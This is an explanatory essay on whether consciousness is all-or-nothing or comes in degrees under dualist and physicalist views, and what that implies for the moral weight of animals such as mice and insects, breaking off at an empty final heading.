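# Dualism, physicalism and whether consciousness comes in degrees: what follows for moral weight

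## What do dualism, physicalism and "degrees of consciousness" mean?

The mind-body problem is how conscious experience relates to the brain and the rest of the physical world. Dualists hold that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Physicalists hold that everything is physical, including minds. The dispute bears on ethics because many philosophers think that conscious beings matter morally for their own sake and that rocks do not. If a creature simply has consciousness or lacks it, as it might have or lack a soul, it seems natural to count every conscious being equally. But if consciousness is a physical or computational process, then since brains differ in size and design, perhaps a bee has less of it than a person does, and perhaps a bee's suffering counts for less. Whether either argument holds up depends on the meaning of several terms that people often use loosely, starting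 with "conscious".

### Consciousness

In everyday speech, a conscious person may be awake, responsive to questions, or self-aware. Philosophers who write about the mind-body problem usually mean phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to undergo it. The phrase "something it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 article "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" The philosopher Andrew Y. Lee points out in *The Light & the Room* that a dreamer is neither awake nor responsive but may still be phenomenally conscious, since the dream may feel like something.

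The phrase "something it is like" helps only readers who already partly understand the idea. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, therefore defines consciousness by example, as the most obvious feature that all his positive examples share and all his negative examples lack. The positive examples include seeing black text on a white page, feeling a headache, running "Happy Birthday" through one's head, feeling sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreaming. The negative examples include growing fingernails, absorbing fat in the gut, knowing that six times four is twenty-four while thinking about something else, and the brain's response to an image that appears for a few milliseconds before another covers it.

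Schwitzgebel avoids defining consciousness by what it does, because researchers disagree about what it does, or whether it does anything. He also deliberately leaves hard cases open, such as whether snails feel anything, so that they can be investigated. He therefore doesn't use "conscious" to mean "sensitive to stimuli", which would make a snail that pulls in its eyestalk at a touch conscious by definition, or "able to report one's own states through sophisticated introspection", which would exclude the snail by definition.

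### Dualism, physicalism and zombies

According to substance dualism, a conscious subject is, or has, a non-physical thing such as a soul. In the best-known version, from the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that the essence of a mind is thought, which for him included every conscious state, and that the essence of a body is extension in space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), revised in 2025, distinguishes two traditional ideas of a "substance": a thing that can exist by itself, and a single, unified thing that persists through time. Descartes's minds fit both ideas, but a dualist can accept only the second. Martine Nida-Rümelin, for example, defends a unitary immaterial subject without supposing that it could exist apart from a body.

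Property dualists hold that a human being is a physical thing with no soul, but has conscious properties that are not physical. Laws of nature link these properties to the brain, so that whenever a brain is in a certain state, a certain experience occurs. The philosopher Herbert Feigl called such laws "nomological danglers" because they are additions to physical law that nothing further explains. David Chalmers's 1996 book is a standard defence of the position.

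People sometimes use the same name for a weaker claim, that nobody can translate the vocabulary of psychology into that of physics. Nobody can translate "hurricane" into the vocabulary of physics either, because hurricanes vary in their physical make-up, but no one concludes that a hurricane has some non-physical ingredient. Physicalists can accept this claim about vocabulary while rejecting non-physical properties.

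Physicalism, or materialism, is the view that consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this with an example from David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing in at least one dot. Likewise, if physicalism is true, no possible world could match ours in every physical respect but differ in what anyone feels. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, and say that the facts about experience supervene on the physical facts.

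Supervenience is necessary for physicalism but probably not enough for it. A "necessitation dualist" agrees that the physical facts fix the mental facts in every possible world, but holds that the mental facts are of a different kind. So many physicalists require a closer connection. Some say that conscious properties are identical with physical ones, and others say that physical processes realize or ground them, roughly as the arrangement of the dots makes the picture symmetrical.

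A philosophical zombie is a being exactly like a conscious person in every physical respect, but with no experience at all. It winces, complains of headaches and may talk about consciousness. Few people, if any, think that zombies exist, but some philosophers think they are possible. If they are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on zombies, physicalism seems to be false, because all the physical facts could be in place without the experience. Property dualists who accept this possibility can still hold that zombies exist only in worlds with different laws, and that the laws of our world guarantee experience to every normally working human brain.

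The form of physicalism that matters most for moral weight is the computational view, which holds that being conscious consists in running certain computations. A computation is, roughly, a pattern in which a system's internal states change in response to inputs and to one another. A calculator with brass gears can carry out the same computation as one with silicon chips. On this view, a brain and something physically quite unlike a brain can also carry out the same computation, and if it is the right sort, both are conscious. Other physicalists identify consciousness with a particular kind of biological activity. A superficially similar dualist position holds that, by a law of nature, consciousness always accompanies certain computations but is distinct from them.

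Illusionists are physicalists who argue that phenomenal consciousness does not really exist. According to Keith Frankish, whose work prompted Schwitzgebel's definition, people have brain states that dispose them to judge, mistakenly, that they have experiences with a special felt quality. Schwitzgebel replies that his examples pick out something real, without assuming that it is non-physical, private or impossible to be wrong about. Illusionists can still discuss which animals are conscious. In a later article on borderline cases, Schwitzgebel invites anyone who rejects the philosophers' concept to read "conscious" as meaning some scientifically respectable property that the clear cases have and the clear non-cases lack.

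Physicalism is the most popular of these positions among professional philosophers. In a 2020 survey reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51 percent accepted or leaned towards it, compared with 22 percent for dualism. Another 8 percent favoured panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter are at least partly mental.

### Theories of which processes are conscious

Physicalism is the view that consciousness is physical, but it doesn't specify which physical processes are conscious. Several competing theories address that question.

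According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, some minds have a central system, or workspace, whose information is available to many other systems, such as memory and reasoning. A state is conscious when its content enters this workspace and becomes available across the brain. Most of what the brain processes never enters the workspace.

Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner has another mental state that represents it. On this view, a person might register a red light without experiencing red. They consciously experience red when their mind also represents itself as seeing red.

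Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to a system's causal structure. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do if the system were cut into separate pieces. According to the theory, the higher a system's Φ, the more conscious it is. The theory differs from the computational view because Φ depends on a system's physical wiring rather than its program, so two machines running the same software can have different Φ.

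A dualist can use theories of this kind too. A physicalist treats consciousness as identical to global broadcast, while a property dualist can say that a law of nature makes consciousness occur when global broadcast does.

### What "less conscious" can mean

Suppose that someone calls a honeybee less conscious than a dog. The remark could be about any of four things.

The speaker may think that the bee is a borderline case, so that it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be a bee. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, compares being conscious to being bald or green. Some men have too much hair to be plainly bald and too little to be plainly not bald, and turquoise is sort of green. Being exactly equal to four, by contrast, has no borderline cases. A borderline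 case is different from one that is merely hard to know about. Doctors may have no means of telling whether an unresponsive patient feels anything, but there may still be a fact of the matter. A borderline experience is also different from a blurry one. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles, but it determinately feels like something to picture that hen.

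Alternatively, the speaker may accept that the bee is determinately conscious and mean that it has less consciousness than the dog. Consciousness would then be a degreed property, one that things can have more or less of. Lee compares it to a lamp with a dimmer, and stresses that even the dimmest light is on. In his view, one creature would be more conscious than another if it had more of whatever consciousness turns out to be. Lee (2020) notes in *Does sentience come in degrees?* that the degrees need not be continuous, since a dimmer with ten settings still produces degrees of brightness.

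Or the speaker may be talking about the bee's experiences rather than its consciousness as such. Perhaps its pains are milder than a dog's, or its world is less detailed. Intensity (how strong an experience feels) and richness (how detailed it is) clearly vary, even within one person over an afternoon. But a thing can vary in its features without varying in how much it is that kind of thing. A taller tree, for example, is not more of a tree. Lee distinguishes the light from the room it illuminates. The light stands for whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and the room for the particular way it feels. A person with a migraine and a person with a faint itch are in very different rooms, but it does not follow that the light is brighter in one of them.

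Finally, the comparison may be about the number of subjects or experiences. A hive contains thousands of bees, so if bees are conscious, it contains thousands of subjects. One subject can also have several experiences at once, such as a toothache and the sound of rain. Philosophers dispute whether two identical brains in identical states would contain twice as much of the same experience as one. However we count them, more subjects or more experiences do not make any one subject more conscious.

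Writers on consciousness sometimes treat borderline cases and degrees as a single question. Lee argues that they are two, and that an answer to one leaves the other open. Familiar properties fill every combination:

| | Comes in degrees | Does not come in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Has no borderline cases** | mass | being a quark |
| **Has borderline cases** | warmth | being a tree |

Mass, Lee's own example, comes in degrees but has no borderline cases, since one object can have more of it than another but everything either has mass or has none. Being a quark has no degrees or borderline cases. Being a tree has borderline cases, such as some large shrubs, but does not come in degrees. Warmth has both, since lukewarm water is a borderline case of warm water and one bath can be warmer than another. So showing that consciousness has borderline cases would not show that some creatures have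 more of it than others, or vice versa.

The phrase "all-or-nothing" obscures this difference. Some people use it to deny borderline cases, but Lee's 2020 paper uses it to deny degrees. In Lee's sense, being a scientist is all-or-nothing even though the word "scientist" is vague, because nobody is "more scientist" than a colleague. If consciousness is all-or-nothing in both senses, it belongs in the box with quarks, because each creature determinately has it or determinately lacks it, and no conscious creature has more of it than another.

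### Moral status and moral weight

A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog is wrong at least partly because of what it does to the dog, whereas smashing a vase may be wrong, but only because of what the vase means to somebody. Moral weight is how much a being, or one of its interests, counts relative to others. Someone can be sure that hens have moral status without knowing whether a hen's broken leg matters as much as a person's, a tenth as much, or less. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, separated the two issues in its report on which creatures are conscious and left moral weight for later work. But usage varies, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* takes theories of moral status to cover both which entities matter and how much they matter.

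Moral weight can attach to an interest or to a whole being, and the two weights may differ. Suppose a hen and a person feel pains of the same intensity and duration. Whether those pains count equally is a question about the weight of two interests. Whether to save the hen or the person from a fire also depends on everything each of them stands to lose. Someone who gives equal weight to equal pains may still suspect that a hen's worst agony is milder than a person's. A creature's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel or fare at a given time. A narrow range would limit how much anyone could help or harm the hen at any moment, even if each unit of its suffering counted in full.

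## Why would all-or-nothing consciousness give equal moral weight?

In "Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?", Brian Tomasik describes a bias he calls "dualist confusion". People who think of consciousness as an intangible, indivisible thing that a brain either has or lacks naturally assume that every conscious brain has it equally. But Tomasik thinks that if consciousness is a collection of computations, treating all conscious minds as equal is "almost obviously untenable", because they may differ greatly in construction, function and complexity.

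Tomasik once found it natural to think of consciousness as all-or-nothing. In *Sentience and brain size*, a discussion forum post, Tomasik (2009) responded to people who had suggested to him that a creature's capacity to suffer grows with its brain. The idea surprised him because, to introspection, "consciousness feels like a binary state". He was aware and feeling emotions as he wrote, and under general anaesthesia he would be neither. He admitted that this proved little, since his brain had stayed the same size throughout his adult life and he could not have noticed any effect of size.

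In 2012 he added a note saying that he had written the post when he was "confused about consciousness" and had not fully understood the reductionist view of it. In *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) argued that consciousness must have fuzzy boundaries if it emerges from many physical parts working together. He quoted the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who wrote that anyone who still insists the "spark" of consciousness is either present or absent is "lapsing back into dualism".

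Someone can give up the all-or-nothing view of consciousness and still take equal moral weight seriously, as Tomasik did in the 2012 note. He was still unsure whether more powerful brains deserve more weight, and he felt some pull towards the idea that a single organism's unified experience matters most. Pricking his finger may activate more neural tissue in him than a fatal electric shock does in a fruit fly. But the pinprick is trivial to him, while the pain before death is the most overwhelming thing in the world to the fly.

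### The steps of the argument

Tomasik describes the route from binary consciousness to equal weight in a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every creature is either determinately conscious or determinately not conscious. There are no borderline cases.
2. No conscious creature is more conscious than another. There are no degrees.
3. How much an interest counts depends only on its owner's consciousness and on how strong the interest is.
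4. Therefore, if two conscious creatures have equally strong interests, those interests count equally.

The first premise does not by itself imply equal moral weight. If consciousness were like mass, which has degrees but no borderline cases, a person and a mouse could both be determinately conscious even if the person had a thousand times as much consciousness. The person's pain might then count a thousand times as much as an equally strong pain in the mouse.

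The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone, because it concerns only conscious creatures. The first premise extends the result to the whole animal kingdom, so that every creature's interests get either full weight or none. Without that premise, there may be creatures, perhaps bees, for which the argument gives no definite answer.

The first two premises also don't establish equal moral weight without the third. Every quark is fully a quark, but a top quark is tens of thousands of times as massive as an up quark. Likewise, a person and a mouse might be equally conscious but differ in some other way that affects how much their pains count. The third premise rules this out, but it is a moral claim that no theory of what consciousness is made of could establish.

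Some philosophers deny that equally conscious beings must have equal moral weight. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, discusses a case from Shelly Kagan's book on how to count animals. A person and a mouse have toothaches of equal intensity and duration, and there is only enough painkiller for one. Kagan is strongly inclined to help the person because he thinks she has a higher moral status. In his view, that status comes from being rational and self-aware, so he does not need to suppose that she is more conscious than the mouse.

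McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, asks readers to imagine individuals who feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires or intentions. He offers this as intuitive support for the claim that the strength of reasons to prevent suffering depends on the victim's moral status. Someone who agrees with Kagan or McMahan can accept that consciousness is all-or-nothing in both senses and still give equal pains unequal weight.

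### A worked example

Simple arithmetic helps to separate these disagreements. In Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, part of a series from a research organisation that studies animal welfare, the intrinsic value of an experience is its duration multiplied by its intensity, meaning how good or bad it feels. To allow for the possibility that equal pains count unequally, we can add a third factor, c, which depends on whose pain it is:

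how much a pain counts = c × intensity × duration

If all three premises are true, c is the same for every conscious creature, and we can set it at 1. The second premise rules out a creature having a lower c because it is less conscious, and the third rules out its having a lower c because something else lowers its moral status.

Suppose a human has a pain of intensity 6 for ten minutes, and a mouse is in pain for the same time. The units are arbitrary, and the example assumes that intensities are comparable across species.

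| | Mouse's pain | Human's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Same c, same intensity | 1 × 6 × 10 = 60 | 1 × 6 × 10 = 60 |
| Lower c for the mouse | 0.1 × 6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 6 × 10 = 60 |
| Same c, milder pain in the mouse | 1 × 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 6 × 10 = 60 |

In the first case, the two pains count equally. In the other two, it would take ten such mice to balance one human, either because the mouse has a lower c, so that an equally strong pain counts for a tenth as much, or because its pain is milder. Only a lower c conflicts with the argument's conclusion, because that conclusion is about equally strong interests.

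The difference shows up if a worse injury raises the mouse's pain to intensity 6. If c is 1, the pain now counts for 60, as much as the human's, but if c is 0.1, it still counts for only 6.

Kagan's toothache case is hard to interpret for a related reason, as he acknowledges. The mouse may forget its toothache as soon as it ends, while the person will remember hers, perhaps painfully. Someone who prefers to help the person may therefore be responding to a greater total harm, which is a good reason to help her even if c is the same for both.

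### Unequal consideration and unequal interests

The philosopher David DeGrazia drew the same distinction in more general terms in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008). On what he calls the unequal consideration model, a human's interest counts for more than an animal's even when both have the same thing at stake. In the example, this is a difference in c. One version of the model has two tiers, with persons above all other sentient animals (those that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences). Another has a sliding scale, on which great apes and dolphins count a little less than humans, monkeys and elephants count less than apes and dolphins, and rodents count less still.

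On the unequal interests model, equal interests count equally, but humans often have more at stake. Death is the usual example. A drowning mouse loses two or three years of life at most, while a drowning person may lose decades, with a wider range of goods. Letting the person drown is therefore worse, even without discounting the mouse's interests.

DeGrazia is willing to describe this as a difference in moral status. Elizabeth Harman, whom Allegri quotes, thinks that the difference in harm explains enough and that moral status itself is "on/off". Allegri regards their disagreement as verbal. Harman rejects degrees of moral status because she thinks they add nothing to the explanation, so her view does not require consciousness to be on/off too.

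In *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?*, DeGrazia pointed out that if all sentient beings have equal moral status, compelling evidence that insects are sentient would mean that people routinely harm trillions of beings with full moral status. It should then already be urgent to find out whether insects feel anything, but most people don't react that way. DeGrazia took this as a consideration in favour of degrees of moral status, since it suggests that insects would have a lower status than humans even if they were sentient.

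DeGrazia later explained the reaction differently. In *Moral Status* (2021), he and Joseph Millum defend equal consideration for the comparable interests of all sentient beings. They suggest that insects, if sentient at all, are probably "not very sentient", meaning that their capacity for feelings is limited. An insect might feel pain but not great suffering, and death would hardly harm it. In the formula, they lower the intensity and leave c unchanged.

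This makes it easier to accept that swatting one mosquito is a minor matter, but it is a weaker reason to disregard insects in general. In a 2009 example, Tomasik assumed a billion billion insects, a one-in-ten chance that they are sentient, and suffering a thousand times less intense than a human's. Multiplied together, these figures give the equivalent of a hundred trillion humans, about ten thousand times the number of people he assumed.

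Tomasik accepts that DeGrazia's distinction would be real if people could measure suffering clearly. Suffering might, for example, be just the number of times that unmistakable "pain neurons", found in both human and raccoon brains, fired. If the raccoon's fired less often, it would have a weaker interest, and discounting its suffering any further would be unequal consideration.

But he thinks suffering is much harder to define. People judge how much a creature suffers partly from objective measures and partly from their own moral reactions. So when someone says that a human suffers more than a raccoon, they are partly saying that they care more about the human. Someone who gives the mouse's pain an intensity of 0.6 may already have included the discount that someone else would put into c.

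The choice of scale can also move a difference from one factor to the other. If each creature's worst possible pain is set at 10, a mouse's worst pain and a person's get the same number by definition, and any difference between them has to be included in c. Tomasik suggests that this may be why DeGrazia's 2008 paper treats differences in sentience as a matter of unequal consideration.

How clearly the two models can be distinguished depends on what one thinks experience is. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), Tomasik thinks that a system's degree of consciousness depends on how well it fits a many-sided concept. If that is right, there may be no precise fact about how strong the mouse's pain is apart from how people choose to apply the concept. But someone who thinks that a pain has a definite felt intensity, regardless of what anyone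 cares about, can still distinguish the two models. On that view, whether the mouse hurts as much as the human is a question of fact, even if nobody could find out the answer.

### Explaining away an intuition

Tomasik's remark about dualist confusion is mainly a debunking argument, an attempt to explain away an intuition. Kahane (2011) sets out the general form of such arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. A causal premise identifies what explains someone's belief, an epistemic premise adds that this cause does not track the truth, and the conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. In Tomasik's case, the belief is that all conscious minds count equally, and the alleged cause is a mistaken picture of consciousness as a single indivisible thing.

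Such an argument does not show that the belief is false. If someone flips a coin to decide whether to believe it will rain, the belief is unjustified, but it may still rain. Likewise, equal weight could be correct even if everyone who believed in it did so out of confusion.

The causal premise is also demanding because, as Kahane points out, the distorting cause must leave no room for better reasons that support the belief. People may have reasons for equal weight that do not rest on dualism. The binary picture of consciousness does not have to come from dualism either. In his 2009 post, Tomasik compared being conscious to computing a factorial (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to a given number). A program either computes factorials or it doesn't, regardless of how long its code is or how much work the machine has to do. If being conscious is like that, someone who holds the computational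 view could accept that consciousness has no degrees without believing in a soul or any other non-physical ingredient.

Debunking arguments can also count against both sides of a dispute. Tomasik himself notes that people have a vested interest in disregarding small brains, because life is much harder for anyone who has to worry about mice and insects. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum warn that the people who judge animals to have a lower status benefit from that judgement. Self-interest is an obvious possible explanation for the common lack of concern about insects, which DeGrazia once counted in favour of degrees.

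Tomasik does not think the question of moral weight has a right answer, which raises a further difficulty for his argument. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments make sense only if there are objective truths about value that our beliefs could get wrong. Tomasik can reply that the mistake he has in mind is about consciousness, not value. People whose moral attitudes rest on a false picture of the mind may want to revise those attitudes once they see the mistake, whether or not there are moral truths.

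Tomasik also makes the positive claim that conscious minds differ too much to count equally. This needs a separate argument, because not every difference between minds has to matter morally. A brass calculator and a silicon one differ greatly in construction, but neither gives a better answer to the same sum. Anyone arguing for unequal weights has to say which differences matter and why. Tomasik is undecided about this, but he thinks that neither weighting minds purely by brain size nor weighting them all equally is quite right.

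## Does dualism make consciousness all-or-nothing?

Tomasik and Blackmore associate the all-or-nothing view of consciousness with dualism. Some dualists have reasons to deny that consciousness has borderline cases. But the argument for equal weight depends on a separate claim, that consciousness has no degrees, and it is much less clear that dualists have to accept that claim.

### Souls

In the Sixth Meditation (1641), Descartes argued that the mind, unlike the body, has no parts. He held that losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind, and that willing, understanding and sensing are not parts of it, because the same mind does all three.

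If being conscious were just having a soul, consciousness would not come in degrees, because a creature with a soul would have a whole one and none could have more soul than another. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, and that most theories imply that it does. The soul view would be an exception.

Substance dualists don't have to hold that consciousness is all-or-nothing. John Locke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refused to conclude that a man has no soul merely because he is not aware of it in his sleep. If a soul can exist through a dreamless sleep, having a soul is not the same as being conscious. The soul's consciousness could vary even though the soul has no parts to gain or lose.

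Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's system differed from Descartes's, but he too thought that minds have no parts. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance. Yet he allowed for infinitely many degrees of consciousness. Moses Mendelssohn later argued that a soul without parts could not gradually perish. Immanuel Kant replied that it could still fade away, because consciousness always has a degree that can diminish.

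Even two souls that are exactly alike could have experiences of different strength and richness, just as one person's experiences vary over a day. If what a soul feels depends on its brain, differences between brains will matter too. A mouse's brain might produce only mild pains in a soul that would feel agony if it had a human brain. The mouse and the person would then have unequal interests even though their souls were equal. Equal souls would also make only the creatures that have them equal, and Descartes thought that only humans have such minds.

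### The intuition that minds are simple

Tomasik suspected that people think of minds as indivisible without realising it. *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (Barnett 2008) gives this suspicion some support. It makes sense to ask, as Barnett does, what it was like to be Descartes writing the *Meditations*, or Thomas Hobbes fleeing the English Civil War. But it seems absurd to ask what it was like to be the pair of them, because a pair of people isn't the sort of thing that could feel anything.

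The whole population of the world seems no better a candidate for consciousness than a pair of people, so the problem is not just that a pair has too few parts. Nor is it just that the people are already conscious, because a pair of carrots seems no better. Barnett concludes that people ordinarily think of a conscious being as simple, meaning that it is not made up of other things.

Barnett thinks that when people call a human body conscious, they usually mean that a conscious being occupies it. This would answer the obvious objection that people call bodies conscious even though bodies have many parts. We can imagine waking up to find that we have swapped bodies with Paul McCartney, but we can't imagine a desk swapping bodies with a chair, because we think of a desk, unlike ourselves, as identical to its body.

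Barnett argues that several famous intuitions, including the intuition that zombies are possible, rest on the assumption that conscious beings are simple. He does not claim that this assumption is true, and he thinks a strong argument against it would be a strong argument for dismissing those intuitions. If he is right, some influential arguments for a sharp boundary are less secure than they look, because they start from the possibility of zombies.

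Some dualists argue in the opposite direction, from vagueness to the soul. *Robinson's Regress Argument from Vagueness to Dualism* (Zimmerman 2020) examines one such argument, by Howard Robinson. There is no exact answer to which particles belong to a brain. Robinson holds that things with vague boundaries exist only because minds classify the world in certain ways. But if minds also existed only because minds classified them, there would be a regress, so he concludes that a mind cannot be a brain.

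Zimmerman also believes that people are immaterial, but he thinks materialists can resist this argument. It takes a mind to notice a pattern, but the pattern could exist without anyone noticing it. And the fuzzy edges of a brain do not make it vague whether its owner is conscious, because a person is determinately conscious if every reasonable way of drawing those edges takes in something conscious.

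### Goff's argument for a sharp boundary

Property dualists do not believe in indivisible souls, so they need another reason to think that consciousness has no borderline cases. Goff (2014) argues in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* that many of them hold views that provide one.

Goff has in mind people who became property dualists because of the zombie argument or the knowledge argument. In the knowledge argument, a scientist called Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never left a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that some facts are not physical.

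Goff's argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody could work out from the physical facts alone, just by reasoning, whether anything is conscious. Goff calls this "conceptual dualism".
2. Anyone who has the concept of consciousness can know by reflection what it is for something to be conscious. Goff calls this "phenomenal transparency".
3. A word is vague because its users have not settled on one of several possible precise meanings.
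4. Reflection does not reveal several precise meanings that "conscious" might have.
5. Therefore, it is never vague whether something is conscious.

To explain the second premise, Goff imagines that David's favourite property is being a sphere. Someone who thinks of this property only as "David's favourite property" does not know what it takes to have it, while someone who thinks of it as having every point on the surface equally far from the centre does. Goff argues that the property dualist must hold that we can likewise tell from the concept of consciousness what it takes to be conscious. Otherwise a physicalist can reply that consciousness is a physical property, but that we cannot tell this from our concept of it. Zombies would then be conceivable but impossible, and Mary would have gained only a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

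The third premise is a popular theory of vagueness, on which a word is vague because its speakers haven't chosen between several precise meanings. "Tall" could mean "at least six feet tall" or "at least six feet one inch tall", and English speakers have never settled on one. A man on the borderline has an exact height, and only the word is vague. If the concept of consciousness is as revealing as the second premise implies, reflection should also reveal any precise meanings it could have. Goff can't find any. One inner life can be richer than another, but he thinks a thing either has an inner life or has none. Someone who defined consciousness by what it does could offer a range of precise definitions, but those definitions would let us deduce consciousness from the physical facts, which conflicts with the first premise.

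Our concept of consciousness may reveal only part of what consciousness is. Goff replies that the zombie and knowledge arguments would still depend on at least one aspect of consciousness that we fully understand and cannot deduce from the physical facts. His argument would then apply to that aspect.

### From a sharp boundary to conscious salt

Goff then argues that such a boundary would be very odd. In the Bible, God turns Lot's wife into a pillar of salt. Suppose God does it gradually, adjusting one particle at a time. If she is conscious at the start, the salt is not conscious at the end, and there are no borderline cases, then a tiny change to a single particle must end her consciousness.

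Goff compares this to discovering that a blue balloon turns pink only when it contains exact proportions of three kinds of elastic and reaches a size specified to a billionth of a millimetre. Nobody would accept that as a basic law of nature, and a basic law that made consciousness depend on the exact arrangement of every particle in a body would be even more arbitrary. Goff concludes that these property dualists should accept that the salt is conscious too. The same reasoning applies to a rabbit that God slowly turns into a table, and so to large objects in general. According to *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michael Tye has also turned to a form of panpsychism to avoid a sharp line.

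This result would complicate any attempt to derive a simple ethics from dualism. If every conscious being has moral status, pillars of salt would have it too. They might have no interests, or very weak ones, but consciousness would no longer help us tell which things matter.

A property dualist can avoid Goff's conclusion by adopting another theory of vagueness, but a more interesting reply is to suppose that, by a law of nature, the strength of a creature's experience is proportional to some physical quantity. As God alters Lot's wife, the quantity falls, and her experience fades with it until both reach zero. One particle still makes the final difference, but only between a minute trace of experience and none. Zero is also a less arbitrary place for a boundary than the balloon's exact size. Goff himself sees nothing implausible in a law that requires at least four particles for consciousness,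 because such a law does not involve absurdly precise values.

A drawback of the reply is that many simple things may have a little of the quantity, and so a little experience. But the reply also suggests that a sharp boundary is more plausible if experience weakens near it. Property dualists who accept Goff's first conclusion therefore have a reason to favor the view that experience varies in strength.

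### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, argues for a sharp boundary in a different way. His first premise, the Positive Characterization Thesis, is that every borderline case has some description that would show a fully competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, if Al is in a room of ordinary European men, the description "five feet ten" shows why he is a borderline case of "tall". The description "borderline case of tall" doesn't count, because it doesn't show why he is borderline.

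The second premise is that zombies are conceivable. We can't rule out by reasoning alone that a creature is a zombie, however much we know about its physical make-up and behaviour and however well we understand the word "conscious". Simon infers that no purely physical description could show that a creature is borderline conscious, because showing this would rule out that the creature is determinately a zombie.

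This excludes most of the examples philosophers have offered, such as a brain whose neurons drift gradually apart, a slug, or a signal that reaches almost enough of the brain to count as globally broadcast. Simon then considers descriptions in terms of experience. Tye once described someone listening through headphones to quieter and quieter sounds until they no longer know whether they have heard anything. Simon replies that there may be an exact point at which the experience stops, even if the listener can't find it. Describing a creature as having a borderline pain and no other experience doesn't help either, because someone would then have to explain what makes the pain borderline. Simon finds no description that works and therefore concludes that there are no borderline cases.

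Simon's argument does not assume dualism. Many physicalists agree that zombies are conceivable and deny only that they are possible, and Simon thinks his conclusion holds on their view as well. He allows one possible exception, Russellian monism, on which matter has an inner nature that physics does not describe. If people came to understand that nature, they might gain the concepts to describe borderline cases of consciousness.

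The Positive Characterization Thesis is open to challenge. David Papineau, a physicalist, thinks our concept of consciousness may not settle whether it refers to an ability to make judgements about one's own mental states or to the brain processes that give humans this ability. A silicon duplicate of a person would have the ability without the brain processes, so there might be no fact about whether it was conscious. Ordinary speakers, however competent, could not discover this by reflecting on the word.

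Simon could reply that such a case is indeterminate but not vague. He uses "borderline" only for vagueness, and he leaves open whether consciousness could be indeterminate in some other way. But this distinction does not defend the first premise of the argument for equal weight, which rules out indeterminate cases of every kind.

Simon also accepts that consciousness may vary in intensity. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not show that a mouse's consciousness is as intense as a person's.

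### Dualists who can accept borderline cases

Not all property dualists need a sharp boundary. According to Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, only "strong dualism" excludes borderline cases. Strong dualism holds that the properties that make up conscious experience are fundamental, meaning they belong to the small set of basic properties that fix all the others. It also holds that every fundamental property is either physical or experiential, with no overlap or grey area between the two groups.

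Suppose a fetus has a property that is a borderline case of an experience. If the property is not fundamental, it is definitely not an experience, because all experiences are fundamental. If it is fundamental, it is either physical or experiential, and if there is no grey area between the two, it is definitely one or the other. Either way, it is not a borderline case.

Perkins assumes that it is always definite whether a property is fundamental. There may be exceptions. For example, someone might think that either "before" or "after" is a fundamental relation, but that nothing settles which. Perkins replies that this problem arises only for pairs of properties that can be defined in terms of each other, and he sees no reason to think that a borderline experience would belong to such a pair.

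A strong dualist must therefore believe that a developing fetus becomes conscious at some exact trillionth of a second. Perkins finds this deeply counterintuitive, though he acknowledges that people who reject borderline cases of consciousness may count it in the view's favour. Other dualists can avoid this conclusion. A "weak dualist" allows that some physical properties are borderline cases of experience. A "triadist" believes in a third group of fundamental properties, neither physical nor definitely experiential, which a borderline conscious creature could have. Perkins expects many dualists to find weak dualism too timid and triadism too extravagant.

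A sharp boundary would be a problem for dualism as well as physicalism. Antony (2008), in *Are Our Concepts conscious state and conscious creature Vague?*, argues that the concept of a conscious state is sharp. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if the concept is sharp and correct, it rules out common versions of dualism, functionalism (which defines mental states by what they do) and the identity theory (which equates conscious states with brain states).

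It is hard to give consciousness a sharp boundary in a theory that ties it to a complex physical or functional property. For example, there is no exact number of brain systems that information must reach before it counts as globally broadcast. So a physicalist who identifies consciousness with global broadcast cannot easily accept a sharp boundary, and neither can a dualist who believes in a law that consciousness occurs whenever there is global broadcast. To get a sharp boundary, the dualist needs a law that ties consciousness to something more precise.

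### Laws that allow degrees

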